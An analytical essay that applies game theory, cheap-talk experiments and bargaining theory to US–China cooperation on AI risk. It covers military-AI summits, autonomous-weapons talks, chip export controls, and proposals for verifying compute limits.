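Imagine two states that each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their most dangerous AI projects or race ahead with them. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

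| This state's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 5 |

Both states do best if both restrain, which is worth 10 to each, but a state that restrains alone gets nothing. A state that races gets 7 if the other restrains and 5 if the other also races. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain. For that state, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 2*p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 62.5%.

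This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to restrain itself if it is confident enough that the other will too. A state that thinks the other is 50% likely to restrain itself will race, because racing is worth 6 to it and restraint only 5. If several good meetings raise its estimate to 70%, restraint is worth 7 and racing 6.4, so it will restrain itself even though its preferences haven't changed.

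Suppose instead that a lead in AI is worth more, so that a lone racer gets 12. Racing is then worth 5 + 7*p*, which is more than 10*p* for any *p*. Even a state certain that the other will restrain itself would get 12 by racing and only 10 by restraining itself. Complete trust only narrows the advantage of racing from 5 points to 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues described.

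Verification, meaning ways to check that the other party is keeping its word, can turn the second game back into the first. If a lone racer has a 50% chance of being detected and the penalty is 10, its expected payoff falls from 12 to 7. Trust can then affect the choice, because a state does better by holding back if it is more than 62.5% confident that the other will too.

| Chance of detecting a lone racer | Its expected payoff | Confidence needed for restraint to pay |
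|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 10 | No level is enough |
| 30% | 9 | 83% |
| 50% | 7 | 62.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 45% |

Inspectors can also wrongly penalise a state that is showing restraint. If this happened 10% of the time, restraint would score one point less on average, and the threshold at 50% detection would rise to 75%.

No court can fine the United States or China, so the realistic penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing too. If it starts early enough, both end up with 5. With a 50% chance of detection, the lone racer can then expect 8.5, halfway between 12 and 5, and the state it deceived can expect 2.5 instead of 0. The threshold is again 62.5%. This penalty works only if the deceived state finds out in time to catch up.

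Nobody knows how opposed the interests of the United States and China really are, partly because that depends on disputed facts about AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) treats human extinction as a plausible result of building superintelligence too early. Anyone who agrees will see little value in winning the race, but a general who expects superintelligence to be controllable and to bring lasting military dominance may value a lead very highly. If dialogue changed the general's mind about the danger, it could also change what the general wants.

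### What a promise is worth

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise of restraint tells the other state nothing, even in the assurance game. A state that secretly plans to race still wants the other to show restraint, because it will then get 7 instead of 5. It will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because they don't directly change the payoffs or bind anyone.

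Other theorists suspected that talk would still help. Joseph Farrell argued that much depends on whether a player decides before or after speaking. A state that has already decided to race has a reason to lie, but one that hasn't decided, and expects the other to believe its promise, does best by keeping it, since it gets 10 for keeping the promise and 7 for breaking it.

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona, most of them students. One member of each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper for the other to read, and then both chose. In assurance games, pairs reached the best joint outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. When senders instead had to choose their move before writing the message, the results were much closer to Aumann's prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to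 cooperate, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a less encouraging experiment with 160 people in Manchester. Both players could announce their intentions, and the experiment compared two games with slightly different payoffs. In one, a cautious player got the same amount whatever the other did, and so had no reason to mislead the other player. Talk raised the rate of the best joint outcome in this game from 2% to 70%. In the other game, Aumann's objection applied, and talk raised the rate only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even after both players had promised to cooperate, fewer than half of the moves in this second game were cooperative.

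The two experiments gave conflicting results for the kind of game that matters most here. Differences in risk cannot explain the conflict, because the second Manchester game and the riskiest Barcelona game both required 87.5% confidence for cooperation to be worthwhile. Perhaps one handwritten message is more convincing than two typed ones, but neither experiment tested this. Both experiments suggest that a promise can help when the speaker would benefit from keeping it, and the Barcelona results suggest that it is nearly worthless when the speaker would benefit from breaking it.

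Unlike students who play strangers for a few pounds, governments deal with each other for decades, and a reputation for lying can hurt them. They can also look at what the other side has done. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment that compared messages with information about a player's previous moves. The information about past moves worked better where the payoffs gave people good reason to distrust messages. A government that doubts its rival's promises should likewise find a record of kept promises more convincing than another declaration.

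### Why states misstate their strength

War is costly for both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that leaders know more about their own side's strength than their opponents do, and have reasons to misstate it.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this theory to AI and gives an example in which Strongland has an 80% chance of defeating Weakville. If they are competing for something worth 100 and each would lose 10 by fighting, Strongland can expect 70 from a war and Weakville 10, so both would prefer any settlement that gives Strongland between 70 and 90. But if Strongland's advantage comes from a secret weapon, Weakville may think the chances are even. It will then expect 40 from a war and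 refuse to accept less. That leaves at most 60 for Strongland, which would rather fight because it expects 70 from a war.

Strongland could tell Weakville about the weapon. But Weakville might then copy it or prepare a defence, or it might not believe the claim, since a state without such a weapon would also have reason to claim it had one. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin because Russia would have said much the same if it had been bluffing.

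Secrecy about the most advanced AI models creates a similar problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that no Chinese institution was among them and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. There were obvious security reasons for this, but Chinese officials could not test the model themselves and might have suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities or hiding the most dangerous ones.

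An American official describing such a model at a meeting might exaggerate its abilities to deter an attack or win concessions, or play them down to keep China from hurrying to match it. Chinese officials have the same reasons to mislead Americans about their own unreleased systems. Nearly all Chinese models are open source, so Americans can at least test the ones companies have published.

Fearon argues that a statement is more informative if it is backed by a sacrifice that a bluffer would be unwilling to make. Governments have traditionally backed their statements by mobilising troops or signing alliances. An AI company can give up revenue by delaying a release, or let outsiders test a system it would prefer to keep private. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos was better evidence of danger than a press release alone would have been, but it is still ambiguous because withholding a model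 also keeps a useful tool away from competitors.

Fearon's other main explanation is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose Weakville would accept 20 today but expects Strongland to be unbeatable in two years and to leave it with nothing. Strongland may sincerely promise to keep sharing, but nobody could enforce the promise later. Weakville might therefore prefer to fight now, even if war is worth only 10 to it. The essay on AI and war describes this as the greater danger in the period before one state builds superintelligence. More contact between the two governments would not solve the problem unless they also found a way to limit or share the future advantage.

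### Whose rules, and whose chips

Two governments can trust each other and both want an agreement, yet fail to reach one because they prefer different terms. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* argues that this was the main difficulty in setting international rules for radio, telephones and satellites. States were on the Pareto frontier, where no change can benefit one side without harming another, and they disagreed about which point on it to choose. They created no common rules where powerful states could get what they wanted alone, as in broadcasting and satellite observation. They did create rules where powerful states needed others' cooperation, as in sharing out radio frequencies, and those rules changed as the balance of power changed.

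The dispute over AI chips is largely of this kind. Suppose the United States and China both wanted to limit the computing power available for AI. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If both froze their capacity, the United States would keep its five-to-one lead. If they split their combined 90% equally, the United States would give up two-fifths of its capacity while China tripled its own. Both limits would allow the same total. Better evidence of AI's dangers might make both governments more eager for a limit, but it would not settle which limit to adopt.

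American export controls are meant to preserve the US lead in AI. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. He also wants safety agreements that constrain Chinese AI and place "modest constraints" on American AI. Beijing would probably see this as a proposal to make its inferior position permanent.

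Access to chips could also be a reward for cooperation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that only countries with certified safety rules should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This would give many governments a strong reason to adopt such rules. China would be harder to persuade, because the scheme would build on the export controls that Washington already uses against it.

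MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. They also reject any trade in which China would get better chips in return for restricting its open-source models. Their approach protects technical exchanges from a dispute that neither government is ready to settle, but it also deprives negotiators of one of the few things valuable enough to offer in return for a real sacrifice. Fearon points out that states can usually make a bargain possible by compensating each other or linking several issues. Leaving chips out makes sense while experts are comparing safety tests, but governments could hardly negotiate a limit on AI development without discussing chips.

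### Texts that suit the least willing party

Underdal's "law of the least ambitious programme" states that when everyone must agree, a group can do only what its least enthusiastic member accepts. If nine states would accept ten inspections a year and the tenth would accept only one, they will agree on one. Underdal later added that only states whose participation is essential can limit the agreement in this way. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) noted other limits, for example that the law does not apply where a majority can decide. They also noted that it assumes each state would act alone without an agreement, but an earlier arrangement often stays in force.

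Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea, show the strength and limits of this law. None of the summit texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
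| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The counts come from different sources. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57 countries for The Hague, while Reuters reported more than 60. The figure for Seoul is from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 countries, including three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Pakistan.

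The Hague text won wide support because it required little of participants. They agreed to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda, and a global commission was to study the subject (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The rivals already disagreed about whose rules to build on. The United States presented its own framework, while China recommended working through the United Nations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

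The Seoul text went further, calling for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as Fortune (2024) reported, and China did not sign. Its reason is unclear, because two months later Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use such weapons. China may have objected to the wider wording of the Seoul text's nuclear clause, to something else in the text, or to the forum.

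The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) has no clause on nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls this unsurprising, because every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The summit also did not adopt the global commission's proposal for a permanent dialogue. The text recommends incident reporting, careful testing and training for operators of military AI. But states are to build confidence "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", and they need only consider arrangements for crisis communication.

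The missing nuclear clause fits Underdal's law, but the fall in support does not. No state at these summits had a veto, since any government that disliked the text could leave it unsigned. The hosts softened the text and still lost the support of the United States. Some delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made their governments wary of signing joint agreements, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. If governments refuse for reasons largely unrelated to the text, weaker wording will not win them back. China also declined to sign but promised to work with all countries on governing military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

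The law works better for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries formally proposed negotiations, but no major military power led them. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

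### Do talks buy time for those who want to race?

Tegmark complained after the November conference that states had settled for talking about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year" while the weapons enabled atrocities. Critics of such talks say a state can use them to hold off binding rules while it develops the technology, and can point to its attendance as proof that it is behaving responsibly. Pugwash is a partial precedent, if Barrett is right that Chinese scientists attended partly to obscure their country's nuclear ambitions.

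Defenders reply that governments must set up channels before a crisis, because during one there is no time to decide which office should take a call or what counts as an incident, and nobody will have practised. The history of unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing supports this, although it also shows that having a channel is not enough. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also defended the November result as a "significant achievement", while admitting that others could take a more pessimistic view.

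Whether the talks cause delay depends on what the parties would have done without them. The American and Chinese governments have hardly held back because of their dialogue. Washington tightened its chip controls days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and both countries continued to develop AI. It isn't obvious that either would become more cautious if the dialogue ended. The criticism that the dialogue gives them time to race is therefore weak, though either government may still use it to look responsible.

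The charge is stronger against the weapons talks. Many states want a treaty. As long as they stay in a forum where any single country can block one, opponents lose nothing by agreeing to two more years of talks. The need for crisis channels also does not justify this delay, because two duty offices can exchange messages without 128 countries negotiating a text.

States that want a treaty could set a deadline for consensus talks, after which they would negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and concluded a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently withdrawn. But the treaty bound most of the world's states, which is more than the consensus talks had achieved.

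In the game, the worst outcome for either side is to hold back while the other does not. A government should therefore be wary of giving up an important safeguard or advantage merely because talks are under way. It can offer to give one up if, by an agreed date, the other side takes a step that the government can check.

### Measures each state can take by itself

Governments can take some useful steps without first agreeing on a common text. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests "parallel" discussions and actions. Each country would tell the other how it tests and controls its models, then adopt whatever measures it considered worthwhile. Neither would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's.

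Their main example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, for which Biden and Xi negotiated only when and how to announce a policy each already wanted. Each government likewise has its own reasons to protect AI models from theft and to test whether the models help people make biological weapons. Doing these things makes a country safer even if no other country does them.

Such measures can reduce the harm to a state that restrains alone, but they do not remove the temptation to race. If better defences raised the lone restrainer's payoff in the original game from 0 to 3, restraint would be the better choice for a state more than 40% confident that the other would restrain, instead of 62.5%. In the version where a lone racer gets 12, better defences would not change the choice, because a state would race even if it were certain the other would restrain.

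Parallel measures also depend on sending the right people to the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor results in Geneva in 2024 partly on the fact that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Engineers from both sides could have compared methods of testing a model without settling either subject.

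### Agreements among a few, and warnings to everyone

A smaller group can often agree on more. In November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. The signatories will set up five working groups but impose no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

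Such an agreement achieves less if countries that could undo it stay out. The ten countries can help one another catch smugglers without China's consent, but they don't include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, or Taiwan, which makes most cutting-edge chips. The declaration is also part of Pax Silica, one of the two rival groupings, so China may see the declaration as another attempt to exclude it.

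A pause in AI development would need different members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. A pause agreed between those two countries would therefore be more useful than one agreed among dozens of countries without them.

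Rivals can also warn each other about accidents, and the planned US–China incident channel is meant to let them do so. A country whose AI system has broken into a foreign network by mistake wants the other side to believe that it was a mistake, but so does a country that did it on purpose, which brings back Aumann's problem. A prompt warning with details that helped to stop the damage would be more convincing than an assurance alone.

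### Joint work on verification

Research on verification is worth doing before governments agree on any limits, because some agreements will be impossible without verification, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban found. AI is in some ways easier to monitor than underground explosions. Training the largest models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Belfield points out that only one to three companies in the world can do many of the steps in making those chips.

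He suggests starting with national rules. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, report how their data centres were being used and eventually accept inspections. An auditor could, for example, send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about its work. An international agency could later check that each country was enforcing its rules.

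Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter system, led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level of the proposed ban, as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Groups of more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored buildings, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Interviews and whistleblowers would help reveal breaches of that ban.

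Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their system does not yet exist and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They also warn that progress in AI could make the system less effective. Delay may also make chips harder to find by letting them spread to more places.

American and Chinese engineers could study these problems without either government promising to limit anything. They might rent a few hundred older chips in a third country and take turns trying to hide a training run among ordinary uses of AI while the other team tried to detect it. Neither side would need to reveal its own models or data centres. The exercise would produce an estimate of the chance of detection, which is missing from the game. With the invented payoffs used here, catching one hidden run in five would not make restraint worthwhile, but catching half of them could.
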